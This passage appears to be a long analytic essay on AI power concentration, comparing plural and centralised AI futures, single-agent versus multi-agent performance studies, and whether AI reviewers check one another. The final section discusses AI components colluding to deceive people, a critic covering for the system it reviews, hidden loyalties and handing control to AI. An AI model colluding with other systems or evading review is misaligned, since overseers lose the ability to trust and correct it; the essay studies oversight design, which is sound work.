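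Naam's other main argument is historical. *Two AI futures to choose from*, his essay of July 2026, contrasts a plural future with one in which a single extremely powerful AI keeps everyone safe because trustworthy people built it well and before anyone else. He writes that plural societies have been more resilient and have done more for their people's freedom and well-being. He expects accidents and malicious use in a plural world, as with every technology since the printing press, but says nearly all of those technologies have improved life overall. He attributes some of the greatest catastrophes of the last century to too much power in too few hands. He argues that fears of runaway AI rest largely on thought experiments, so the burden of proof is on those who want central control.

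A reader commented under the essay that diversity isn't automatically good, and asked people to imagine a world with a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. This is a serious objection, because governments have tried hard to keep nuclear weapons in few hands, and it would be odd to blame them for it. History has precedents for letting a technology spread, as with printing presses, and for restricting it. Which precedent applies to AI depends on what people can do with it.

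Naam would reconsider if evidence convinced him that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. This condition doesn't cover the reader's worry that people will use AI to do harm. A model that couldn't threaten humanity by itself might still help a small group make a weapon that could.

His historical argument is strongest on the abuse of power. Past tyrants needed the cooperation of many people, and they still did enormous damage. If Davidson and colleagues are right that AI can remove this need, a future tyranny could be worse and last longer than history would lead us to expect.

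### What a singleton could prevent

Nick Bostrom gives a reason to accept some central control despite this danger. In his 2005 paper on the singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, he argues that it could solve problems that independent powers may not be able to. In an arms race, for example, every state might prefer that nobody build a new weapon, but each builds it because it cannot trust the others to hold back. A singleton could enforce the agreement they all want. Bostrom adds that it could prevent wasteful races to colonise space and restrain a long evolutionary competition in which the fastest-spreading forms of life displaced everything people value.

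Bostrom later extended the case to individuals. "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Suppose physicists had found that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from common materials. Someone would eventually have used one on a city, and then someone else would have done the same. Bostrom thinks a civilisation could survive such a discovery only if it could watch people closely enough to stop nearly every attempt and a global authority could make every state cooperate.

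The danger from individuals grows with their number. If *N* people have access to a technology, and each has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe with it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If a million people each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is about 63%. For a hundred such people it is 0.01%. If good defences cut each person's chance by a factor of a hundred, the risk from the million people falls to about 1%. Naam is in effect betting that widespread AI will improve defences this much, while Bostrom worries that it won't do so for every technology. Each could be right in different fields. People can install a software patch everywhere within days of its being written, but producing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than releasing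 a virus.

A single controller reduces the first kind of risk but might itself do something terrible. Even a well-chosen ruler might have a several percent chance of doing so over a lifetime, and no second centre of power would be left to correct the mistake. Bostrom acknowledges that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it, and that surveillance able to stop a lone bomber would also help a tyrant.

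Bostrom's argument supports a much narrower form of central control than a single AI running everything. To stop people from making a particular weapon, an authority needs the power to detect and prevent a few activities, but it doesn't need to provide everyone's medical care or write their software. If the singleton were a democratic world republic, billions of people would share control of it. A frightening technology may justify strong enforcement, but it is no reason to let 25 people control that enforcement.

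### One Western project

Some plans for governing AI would merge the Western developers of AGI into a single project, probably with close ties to the US government. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines the arguments for this. Supporters expect a merger to reduce racing and improve security.

When several companies compete to build AGI, each has a reason to hurry and neglect safety. A single project would have no Western competitor. It could also combine the computing power that the companies now use separately, which might give the United States a larger lead over China. Supporters favor speeding up early because a country far ahead has time to slow down at the most dangerous stage, between AI of roughly human ability and superintelligence.

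A single project could also make AI models harder to steal, because it would have fewer security systems that could fail and could draw on the government's own specialists. Anyone who copies a model's weights (its trained parameters) gets its abilities without paying to train it. Preventing such theft could reduce the number of people able to use a dangerous model to make weapons.

Forethought thinks both benefits are real but less certain than they appear. Companies sometimes compete to be safer, for example by publishing safety research or looking for faults in one another's systems, and regulation could reduce harmful racing without a merger. China might respond by merging its own developers, perhaps more efficiently. It might also try to slow the American project, for instance by blockading Taiwan. A large government project would be more bureaucratic and perhaps less inventive. If politicians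 had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they would find it harder to pause later, even if the US had a comfortable lead.

A single project would also be a more attractive target. Forethought expects the project's weights to be harder to steal, but it also expects China to try harder to steal them. It concludes that a merger is more likely to stop thefts by weaker groups than thefts by China. The government could also provide strong security for several companies, or require them to have it.

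Merging AI companies into one project would concentrate power. The project would have more resources than any single company has now. Fewer outside experts would have the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing, so hidden loyalties would be harder to find. No competitor would force the project to sell its best systems, so the rest of the world would probably have worse AI. The project and the government would depend more closely on each other, which would leave fewer independent centres of power to resist a coup.

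Careful design could limit some of this. A central project might do only the initial training and the safety tests, then share models nearly as good as its best with many private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. But a company that refuses to sell its best products loses customers to a rival, whereas a central project would share its models only because a rule required it. Forethought has not seen a convincing plan for stopping the project from ignoring such rules once it had enormous power.

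Forethought's best guess is that centralising would probably do more harm than good, because of the risks from concentrated power. It is very uncertain about this, and says it could be wrong if securing several companies proves impossible, regulation fails to reduce racing, or China is unable to keep up. It also puts the probability of disaster from misaligned AI below 10%, which is lower than many people's estimates.

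Whether a merger is worthwhile could depend on how likely an AI takeover is. Suppose a merger cut the risk of takeover by a quarter and added five percentage points to the risk of a dictatorship. If the risk of takeover were 8%, the merger would lower it by only two points, but if it were 40%, the merger would lower it by ten, more than the added risk of dictatorship. People can therefore accept all of Forethought's analysis of power and still support a merger. But they would also have to believe that a merger reduces the risk of takeover, and Forethought thinks that more intense racing with China could cancel the benefit.

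Some people favour planning for a single project because they think it will happen anyway. Training may become so expensive that only one developer can afford it, or the leading developer may improve its own systems so fast that nobody can resist it. Forethought replies that a second developer could be viable if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train. A government could also limit the leader's lead by requiring it to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computation of its best one. Defence contracts would let the government get involved without owning a project. These replies show that centralisation is avoidable, but both policies require the government to act before the leader becomes too powerful to regulate.

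Forethought thinks the choice between a single AI project and several matters less than getting a good version of whichever is chosen. This seems right, but it makes the choice harder. The US government would have to run a single project well or regulate several well, and a government that failed at one would quite likely fail at the other.

### Trusting a careful company, or the AI itself

Another plan is to leave the companies separate but have the most careful ones build powerful AI first. Scott Alexander, a widely read essayist on AI, wants to keep this option open. *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), a reply by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, describes it as Alexander's "plan C". The good companies would build very powerful and dangerous AI as far ahead of everyone else as they can, use their lead to make it safer, and release it just before less careful competitors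 would overtake them.

Buterin objects that this is equivalent to openly nationalist plans to win the race, because in both, people who consider themselves the good side hurry to build something dangerous before the bad side does. He holds this view with only medium confidence. Even if some companies are more careful than others, a few people would have exclusive access to the most capable AI for as long as the lead lasted, which is one of the conditions that Davidson and colleagues warn about. The public would have to rely on the character of those people and of anyone who replaced them.

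Some people would go further and let AI systems make the final decisions. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Alexander separates this idea from a harsher one in *Against Against Handover* (October 2026). Successionists think AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even at the expense of human interests, and almost everyone in AI safety opposes them. Handoverists put human interests first, but think aligned AI systems in positions of control may serve those interests best. Alexander finds the handoverist view plausible. According to Parekh, Alexander's favourite version is a godlike AI that people ask to arrange the world as it sees fit.

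The argument about coups makes control by an AI with good values attractive, because people may abuse great power and such an AI might not. It could also enforce the agreements Bostrom wants without giving any human ruler the power to enforce them selfishly.

Others accept a handover because they see no better plan. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that every alternative he knows, except not building superintelligent AI at all, is either worse or too unstable to last. He thinks most AI companies know that people deeply dislike the idea of a handover but have nothing better to offer. The instability he describes resembles the competitive pressure that Gwern expects to remove people from decisions. An agreement to keep humans in charge would then need enforcement, which again requires some central authority.

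The number of people who hold the view is uncertain. The science writer Ruxandra Teslo estimates that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the companies supports some version of it, as does a higher share of people in core roles at the companies. Parekh says her estimate came from conversations during her first weeks in San Francisco, so it isn't a survey. Teslo thinks the promised utopia looks closer to a dystopia. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, rejected the idea in late November 2026. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, replies that Amodei's writing and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders make it reasonable to infer that the company supports it.

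Handing control to an AI would protect people from a small ruling group only if that group could neither command the AI afterwards nor choose its values beforehand. But somebody has to train the AI, and if it has a hidden loyalty, the public could willingly hand control to a few people without knowing it. Even if the developers are honest, their choice of values might bind everyone for a very long time, including the many people who never wanted a handover and would have little say in it. The proposal also assumes that people can verify an AI's values before they give up the power to correct it. If they get this wrong, the mistake might be permanent, whereas a mistake in a report can go back to the coordinator.

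A more limited transfer of authority looks easier to defend. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, as a soldier can refuse an unlawful order. This would restore part of the check that human officials now provide, without requiring an AI to govern anything. But the system would sometimes disobey the person who controls it, so it would not be aligned in the simple sense that nonplus assumes. Developers would also have to prevent that person from removing the refusal through further training.

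### Many systems under one owner

Suppose a company replaces its single all-purpose AI with a thousand narrow services, a coordinator and several independent reviewers, all of which it owns. Testing and review would reduce the risks of error and attack, but they would do much less to restrain the owner.

Suppose an order needs approval from three reviewers, each with a 10% chance of letting an unlawful order through. If their mistakes are independent, all three will approve an unlawful order 0.1% of the time. But an owner who can retrain or replace the reviewers can make sure that all three approve it. Exclusive access also gives the owner the same advantage over everyone else whether the capability sits in one model or in a thousand.

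Modularity helps if different people control the parts. A company could give each service its own team, require every team to approve changes, and have an outside body hold the permissions for the most dangerous actions. A plotter would then need the cooperation of many people again. This protection depends on those people being able to refuse, so it would disappear if the owner could dismiss them or give their jobs to AI.

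Davidson and colleagues apply the same idea to armies. They recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, and that no single person be able to direct enough of it to stage a coup. The second rule is needed because a defence ministry might buy drones from five competing companies and still run them all through one coordinating program. Whoever controlled that program would control every drone.

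## Whether dividing the work costs performance

Giving different people control of different parts of an AI system is a realistic safeguard only if a system made of parts can do the job well. Designers mostly choose whatever gives the best result for the money. They will build teams of agents without encouragement if dividing a task improves the result. If dividing it makes the result much worse, they will build single agents, and anyone who wants a more modular system will have to pay extra or require it by law. Ngo expected division to reduce performance a lot for work such as understanding an idea.

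Researchers usually test whether dividing the work hurts performance by giving the same job to one agent and to a team. In most of these tests, every agent runs on the same general model or a closely related one, so the comparison mainly measures how much performance is lost when agents pass work to each other. It doesn't measure what a team might gain from specially trained members, which is the benefit Drexler now hopes for.

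### What a message can lose

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do at least as well as a team. They start from the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory. It states that nobody can learn more about something from a processed version of the evidence than from the evidence itself.

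Let *Y* be the correct answer to a question and *C* the full context, meaning the question, the documents and all the reasoning so far. A single agent has the whole of *C*. In a team, the agent that gives the final answer works from *M*, the messages its colleagues wrote after reading *C*. The mutual information I(*Y*; *C*) is the amount, in bits, by which knowing *C* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. Because the messages are connected to the answer only through the context, the theorem gives

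I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*).

The same holds for methods that sometimes make mistakes. If a method finds the right answer from the messages 80% of the time, an agent with the full context could write those messages itself, apply the same method and also be right 80% of the time. The agent therefore never has to do worse, and it may know a better method.

A message can contain half of the evidence and still give no information about the answer. For example, let *Y* be the exclusive-or of two fair coin tosses, which is 1 if the coins land differently and 0 if they land alike. An agent that sees both coins knows *Y* for certain, so I(*Y*; *C*) is 1 bit. If an agent is told only how the first coin landed, I(*Y*; *M*) is 0 and it can only guess *Y*, because the second coin is equally likely to match the first or not.

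*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) uses a version with three coins, in which *Y* depends on whether the number of heads is odd or even. Seeing two of the coins still reveals nothing about *Y*. A worker that passes on only facts that seem to matter on their own would have no reason to mention any of the three. Real work contains milder cases, such as the financial report, where the restated revenue and the jump in the trend line each look unremarkable until one agent sees both.

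The agents can avoid the loss by sharing everything that matters, but they may not. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, a choice among four candidates. All five saw four criteria that favoured a wrong candidate. Each also saw two of six private criteria that favoured the right one. After a debate, the group chose correctly 18.2% of the time, worse than guessing, while one copy with all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time. Every agent mentioned all of its private criteria in only 6% of cases. Larger models probably share evidence better, so the size of this gap is weak evidence about current products.

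The theorem compares what an ideal reasoner could learn from *C* and from *M*, but in practice language models often use long texts badly. Tran and Kiela represent this with a degraded context *C̃*, the part of *C* that the model in effect uses. Neither *C̃* nor *M* can contain more information about the answer than *C*, but the theorem doesn't determine which of the two contains more. A worker that picks ten relevant lines out of a thousand pages may give its colleague more usable evidence than the colleague would have found alone. The theorem also doesn't account for the effort of reasoning. A model can often improve its answer by thinking longer about the same evidence, and a team is one way to supply that extra reasoning.

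### The same budget for thinking

Tran and Kiela therefore ran an experiment that held the amount of reasoning constant by giving each system the same limit on thinking tokens, the words and word fragments a model produces while reasoning before it answers. They tested a Qwen3 model, a DeepSeek model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions whose answers require several linked facts. The questions came from two sets, FRAMES and MuSiQue, with only the four-link questions taken from MuSiQue.

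The single agent could use the whole budget in one call. In the sequential team, a planner broke the question into steps, workers solved them in order with equal shares of the budget, and a final agent combined the results. In the debate, two agents answered separately and criticised each other's answers before a third chose the final answer. In the ensemble, several agents answered independently and a judge picked the best answer. Of the two other teams, one divided the question into parallel subtasks and the other gave its members roles such as sceptic and fact extractor.

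The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four models and both sets of questions.

| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

At 100 tokens, no system could reason usefully. At every larger budget the single agent had the highest average, but by 10,000 tokens its lead over the debate and ensemble teams had shrunk to 0.6 points. Those two teams seem to have trailed mainly because each agent had too few tokens to think with. The sequential team, which depended most on passing intermediate results between agents, stayed about four points behind.

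The headline finding holds less well for the strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. With a budget of 10,000 tokens on MuSiQue, it scored 45.8% as a debating team and 42.8% as a single agent. On FRAMES, its ensemble scored 71.9% and the single agent 69.2%. Tran and Kiela reasonably treat gaps of this size as statistical ties, but the gaps are no evidence that dividing the work hurts performance. The comparison may have slightly favoured the Gemini teams, because the token budgets were only upper limits. A single agent tended to stop well short of its limit, whereas a team made several calls and produced more visible reasoning.

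The mistakes show what each design is good at. On 1,175 MuSiQue questions, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,000 tokens, the single agent alone was right on 124 and the sequential team alone was right on 72. On those 72, the team had usually considered about twice as many people, places and other candidates as the single agent. The single agent had stayed closer to the wording of the question on its 124, and in 23 of these the team had written down the right answer while reasoning but lost it before the end.

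To test the prediction about badly used context, Tran and Kiela damaged the text. With 30% of the tokens masked or replaced by random ones, the single Qwen3 agent still beat the sequential team, but at 70% the team won. When they added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic instead, the single agent stayed ahead throughout. The prediction held, but only under damage far worse than most documents contain. The experiment also used short questions and no tools, conditions in which a single agent should do best, so it doesn't settle what happens in a job that runs for hours.

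### Long jobs and the price of a handover

A single agent's working text grows with every search result and line of code it reads. *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026) points out that the relevant length is the longest text any one agent has to handle, and that subagents reduce it. But subagents have to be told what the job is, so some information gets repeated.

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, turn this trade-off into a formula. They consider a task of *L* steps that succeeds only if every step does. For a step that fails with probability ε, they define *g* = −ln(1 − ε). The sum of *g* over all the steps determines the task's chance of success. The value of *g* for a step rises with the length of the agent's context. In the simplest version, it rises by λ for each token in the context, and each step adds *k* tokens.

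A fresh agent escapes this growth, but it starts from a summary of *s* tokens, and the loss of information in the summary adds a cost *h*. If each agent does one step and hands over to the next, the chain beats the single agent when

*L* > 2(*h* + λ*s*) / (λ*k*).

Their example is an agent that checks a ledger, one transaction per step. The instructions take 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, and a summary takes 300. With *g* = 0.002 + 0.000005 per token and *h* = 0.02, the right-hand side is 21.5, so a single agent should check ledgers of up to 21 transactions and a chain of agents should check longer ones. In a long task, the best number of steps per agent is roughly √(2*h*/λ*k*), which is between four and five here.

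With these invented numbers, a single agent has a 57% chance of checking 20 transactions without a mistake. A chain that hands over after every transaction has a 56% chance, and one that hands over after every five has a 71% chance. With 100 transactions, the single agent almost never succeeds, while the two chains succeed about 5% and 16% of the time. Dividing the work too finely can lose much of the benefit of dividing it.

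If length had no effect on accuracy, λ would be zero and the single agent would win at any length, which matches Tran and Kiela's result. Anchan and Sen also tested the model on a real ledger task. They measured how one AI model's accuracy fell with length and how much a handover hurt performance, then predicted that a chain of agents taking five steps each would overtake a single agent at about 10 steps. The chain did win at 20, 50 and 100 steps, and its success rate was within nine percentage points of the prediction each time. The test covered only one task and one AI model. It also included nothing shorter than 20 steps, so it confirmed the chain's advantage on the longer runs but not the point where the chain overtakes the single agent.

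A handover hurts performance less when an agent can easily describe the state of the work. Anchan and Sen cite a system that completed a million moves of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle without an error by giving each move to a separate call. That puzzle is close to ideal for division because the next agent needs little more than the position of the discs. They also cite a comparison in which six automatic methods of building teams mostly did worse than a single model that answered several times, with the final answer chosen by vote. On one task with a very long context, however, a division designed by experts raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5. The automatic methods failed on that task too, so the gain depended on dividing the work in the right places.

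These results support modular systems less than they first appear to, because the benefit comes from the fresh context. A single agent can also get one by summarising its own work, clearing its memory and continuing, which in Anchan and Sen's model is the same as handing over to another agent. A designer can therefore have the benefit without creating the separate components with defined tasks that Drexler wanted for the sake of testing.

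### Tasks that divide and tasks that do not

Kim and colleagues' comparison is still the widest, and they have since extended it to 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and gave teams and single agents the same total budget. The table shows the single agent's average score on each task and the relative change when a team with a central coordinator, or a group of independent agents, did the work instead.

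| Task | Single agent | Central coordinator | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | 0% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1% | −11% |
| Planning in a Minecraft game | 56.8% | −50% | −70% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −3% | −15% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% | +2% |

These are relative changes. In the best result, on financial analysis, the score rose from 34.9% to 63.1%, a gain of 80.8%. In the worst, on planning, it fell from 56.8% to 17.0%, a loss of 70.0%. The average change over all tasks and teams was −0.3%, which hides these large gains and losses.

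Records of individual runs explain the contrast. In the planning game, a single agent asked to make a wall looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted the wall in three turns. A coordinated team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third to craft the wall, though only the third job was necessary. In financial analysis, a single agent worked through sources one at a time and didn't cover enough of them. The team could study regulatory news, company filings and operations at the same time because none of these depended much on the others.

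Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, relate the effect of dividing work to how the work is structured. They draw the steps of a job as a network and look for single links whose removal would split it into separate pieces. Subagents tended to help where the pieces were loosely connected in this way, while a single agent often did better where the steps all depended on one another. Adding more subagents, or letting subagents create their own, did not reliably help.

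Kim and colleagues give one reason why larger teams disappoint. The number of turns grew roughly with the 1.7th power of the number of agents, so doubling a team more than tripled the turns. With a fixed budget, each agent in a team of more than three or four had very little left for its own reasoning.

The best predictor of whether a team would help was the single agent's score. Once that exceeded about 45%, adding agents usually lowered the score, because there was little left to gain and coordination took as much effort as before. This rule was right for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task in software repair and command-line work. Kim, Gu and colleagues called the threshold a practical rule for choosing a design rather than a universal principle when they published the study in a journal in 2026, as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. That caution is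 justified, because on the office tasks a team of equals that debated scored 66.4%, even though the single agent already scored 62.9%.

The threshold suggests that teams will lose their advantage on any given task as models improve. Teams won't necessarily disappear, though, because people give better models harder tasks, and a single agent may again score below 45% on those.

This study reports an "error amplification" of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for agents under a central coordinator. These numbers are estimates, from the text of the runs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. Independent agents could not have given 17 times as many wrong answers as the single agent, which already failed 53% of the tasks. Counted by failed tasks, the ratio was only about 1.1 to 1.3. The order of the arrangements is still informative, because a coordinator that compares the workers'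 findings can catch a mistake that an independent group would include in its output. After Kim and colleagues controlled for other features of the teams, error amplification had no clear effect on scores by itself, but it was associated with lower scores where the single agent already performed well.

The paper's general formula predicts performance poorly, explaining only about 37% of the variation in scores it had not been fitted to (R² = 0.373). It was better at ranking designs, and its top-ranked design was the best one for 87% of unseen combinations. The software repair and command-line tests had only 20 problems each, so individual scores are uncertain by around 20 points. The newest models tested were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025. The difference between divisible and sequential tasks will probably hold for later models, but the 45% threshold would need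 to be checked before it is applied to a model of late 2026.

### What the extra computation buys

Many impressive results for teams of agents come from comparisons in which the team used more resources. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its research system, led by Claude Opus 4, beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test. One task was to identify all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found them by dividing the companies among subagents, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

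In Anthropic's data, teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and single agents about four times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many as a single agent. Anthropic writes that such systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Although the 90.2% figure is good evidence that the product works, it is therefore poor evidence that a team would beat a single agent given the same resources. The figure also doesn't measure speed. Running subagents and their tools in parallel cut the time for complex queries by up to 90%, which a customer may value even if the answer is no better. Anthropic considered the design a poor fit for work with many dependencies, including most coding at that time.

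A fair test compares a team of agents with a simple alternative that also uses extra computation. The simplest is to ask one model the same question several times and take the most common answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed nine published studies with this comparison in mind. In one of them, which covered 14 combinations of model and test, single attempts averaged 67.0% and debating teams 71.5%, so debate seemed to add 4.5 points. But a vote among five separate attempts, without discussion, averaged 74.7%, which was 3.2 points higher than debate.

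Across the nine studies, teams scored an average of 4.2 points below rivals that took several samples or had a matched budget, and they did no better in 74% of comparisons. The gap was only 1.2 points when the comparison was limited to rivals with a matched budget. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits. The nine also include the work of Tran and Kiela and of Kim and colleagues, so the average partly repeats evidence already described. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore warns against reading it as an estimate for the whole field.

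Leins, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) suspected that researchers put more effort into the instructions for their elaborate systems than into those for the simple system they compare them with. *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?*, from August 2026, controlled for this difference, which earlier comparisons had not controlled for, by giving each method the same budget for automatically improving its instructions. It tested five open-weight models on programming, chess puzzles and mathematics. The largest average gain over a single call was 4.6 points, using roughly two to four times as many tokens. Gains were no larger on harder problems. Results varied widely between models. Picking the best of three attempts at the programming problems raised one model's score by 18 points and lowered another's by four.

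None of their methods divided the work, however. In each one, all the agents worked on the same whole problem, either attempting it or criticising or revising answers to it. The result is a reason to be wary of paying for discussion between agents, but it has less bearing on whether to split a financial report into parts.

Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, tested division directly. A program generated 40 fictional cross-border sales, and the agents worked out the value-added tax by making five decisions, such as which country's rules applied. Santos kept the tools and the coordinator the same and changed only how many workers shared the decisions. One worker making all five scored 72%, five workers making one each scored 77%, and both arrangements in between scored 83%. A single agent without a coordinator, given as many tokens as one of the middle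 arrangements, scored 6.5 points less than that arrangement. With so few cases, the differences could be chance, but the pattern resembles the one in Anchan and Sen's ledger, where moderate division also did best. Santos also inserted one false record that looked valid. Every arrangement then did worse, and the most finely divided ones declined most.

Other tests from 2026 are more favourable to teams. *SwarmBench* (2026) let a single Claude Haiku 4.5 agent keep revising its work until it had spent as much as a team led by the same model. On one of four tasks, this raised its score from 26.2 to 31.3, but the team scored 40.5. Extra spending therefore accounted for about a third of the gap. The team could also use different models as helpers, so the rest of the gap may come partly from those models' abilities and partly from how the lead divided the work.

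*Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) tried something similar with a newer model, GPT-5.5, on questions about collections of data. A system with a coordinator made four to 16 times as many model calls as a single agent. The experimenters then rejected the single agent's answer until it had made as many calls, but this brought its performance only slightly closer to the coordinated system's. Making the agent look at the data at least once helped on questions that one lookup could answer, but hardly helped on those that needed several steps. Even when it made as many calls, the single agent cost only 33 to 62% as much as the coordinated system.

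A team can even cost less than a single agent. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), a coordinated system running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash beat a single agent by 11.0 points on GAIA2, a test with a large set of tools, and cost 36% less per task. Each subagent carried only the tools and text it needed for its part, while the single agent carried everything at every step. The system's developers ran this comparison themselves, but *A Hybrid Agentic AI Framework for Intelligent Supply Chain Analytics* (2026) also found a saving, in a separate field. Its single agent used about four times as many tokens as the team because the single agent's instructions described every role each time. The team performed slightly better than the single agent with models that do not reason at length before answering, and slightly worse with models that do.

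The matched comparisons are hard to reconcile with a general rule for or against dividing the work. Having several agents answer or discuss the same short question is rarely worthwhile. Division seems most useful when a job involves more material than one agent handles well and its parts need few facts from one another. *SwarmBench* suggests that a team can outperform a single agent on such jobs even when both have comparable budgets. Ngo's pessimism seems justified for tightly connected work, but much less so for research that covers many separate sources.

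### From the single agent to the coordinator

The systems that outperformed a single agent usually had a coordinator. Examples are Anthropic's research system, the team in *SwarmBench*, the GPT-5.5 system and the one tested on GAIA2. *MS-Eval* (2026) describes the same design in the widely used coding tools Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Only the main agent can delegate, and each subagent works in isolation with a short list of permitted tools and returns its results to the main agent. Evidence against the single agent is therefore often evidence for a central coordinator. Such a coordinator oversees the whole task and chooses the workers, the same features that make people worry about capability concentration, so these results don't clearly support the hope that engineering will disperse capability.

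Teams without a coordinator sometimes did badly. *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, an article from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, reports that the best coding agents lost nearly half their capability when they shared work in pairs. Diyi Yang, the senior researcher, attributes this to a lack of social skill rather than coding skill. A coordinator is one way to make sure that code written by two agents fits together.

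But the experiments of Kim and colleagues show that a team's success does not always depend on a coordinator. On financial analysis, independent agents that never exchanged messages scored about 55%, compared with 35% for the single agent and 63% for the coordinated team. Roughly 20 points of the coordinated team's 28-point gain over the single agent therefore came from splitting up the work, without anyone directing it during the task. A team of equals that debated scored 60.9%. The equals did better than the coordinated team on web browsing and office tasks, and their success rate over all six tasks was slightly higher, at 47.7% against 46.3%. Anchan and Sen's chain had no permanent coordinator either, since each agent wrote a summary for the next.

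The coordinator also does not have to be the most capable member. With models from all three companies, Kim and colleagues found that strong workers under a weak coordinator outperformed weak workers under a strong one. With Anthropic's models on the web-browsing task, a weak coordinator with strong workers scored 42%, while a team made up entirely of strong models scored 32%. This is consistent with the success of the small Conductor.

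These results justify using a coordinator in many jobs, especially where the parts have to fit together. The comparisons measured the benefit of dividing work and combining the results. None of them isolated a benefit from letting the coordinator hold all the permissions, keep its memory from one customer's task to the next, or approve its own final answer, so they don't justify giving it those powers too.

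## Whether systems made of many agents check one another

Dividing a coordinator's powers helps only if other components detect its mistakes and act on them. Drexler's case for independent reviewers depends on the same condition. A common objection is that very capable AI systems might deceive people together, with the critic covering for the system it was meant to criticise. Drexler replies that such collusion is fragile, and that designers can disrupt it with measures they would want anyway.

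### When collusion fails

Drexler lists five conditions that tend to disrupt collusion:

- The deception needs the cooperation of many components.
- It fails unless every one of them takes part.
- The components have different histories and objectives, and some have the job of opposing others.
- Each component makes a single decision and cannot observe most of what the others do.
- The components lack common knowledge of their situation, so none can be sure what the others know.

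Ordinary good practice provides much of the protection against collusion. When several different systems review an answer, any one of them can expose a deception. Components that keep no memory from one problem to the next cannot build up an agreement with one another. Drexler adds that a system clever enough to infer that the others exist would also infer that some of them are adversaries and that deception is risky.

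Suppose ten critics each have a 20% chance of exposing a deceptive answer. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one exposes it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If they are copies of one model that receive the same information and always decide alike, the chance stays at 20%. Adding critics therefore gives little extra protection unless they differ.

Many current agent teams are far from meeting these conditions. The teams that Vals AI tested had at most six members, all running on one company's models. Agents on a long job may also exchange messages many times and work in a shared folder where each can see what the others have done. Drexler names small numbers, similarity and repeated decisions in full view as factors that make collusion easier. Designers of such teams therefore cannot claim the protection he describes, though this doesn't show that the teams collude.

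### Three reviewers

Reviewers can also fail together without colluding if they have the same blind spot. Suppose three reviewers examine a product with 1,000 faults, and each misses 10% of them. If their misses are independent, about one fault gets past all three, the same 0.1% as in the earlier example of unlawful orders. If half of each reviewer's misses are faults that all three miss, those 50 faults get through and the independent misses add almost none, so the failure rate is about 5%. If all the misses are shared, the rate is 10%, the same as with one reviewer.

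A fourth reviewer of the same quality would cut the failure rate to 0.01% in the independent case. In the half-shared case, the rate would stay at 5% if the fourth reviewer had the same blind spot as the others. Only real differences between the reviewers reduce the shared part of the failure rate, so most of Drexler's measures against collusion don't help either. Reviewers that work in secret and forget everything afterwards will still miss a fault that none of them can recognise.

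### How often models make the same mistakes

Language models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often in their errors. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies, which makes it harder to find independent reviewers among the best models.

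Later studies also found that different models tend to make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

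Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts correlation into a number of independent opinions. If *k* judges have an average correlation of *φ* between their errors, they are worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

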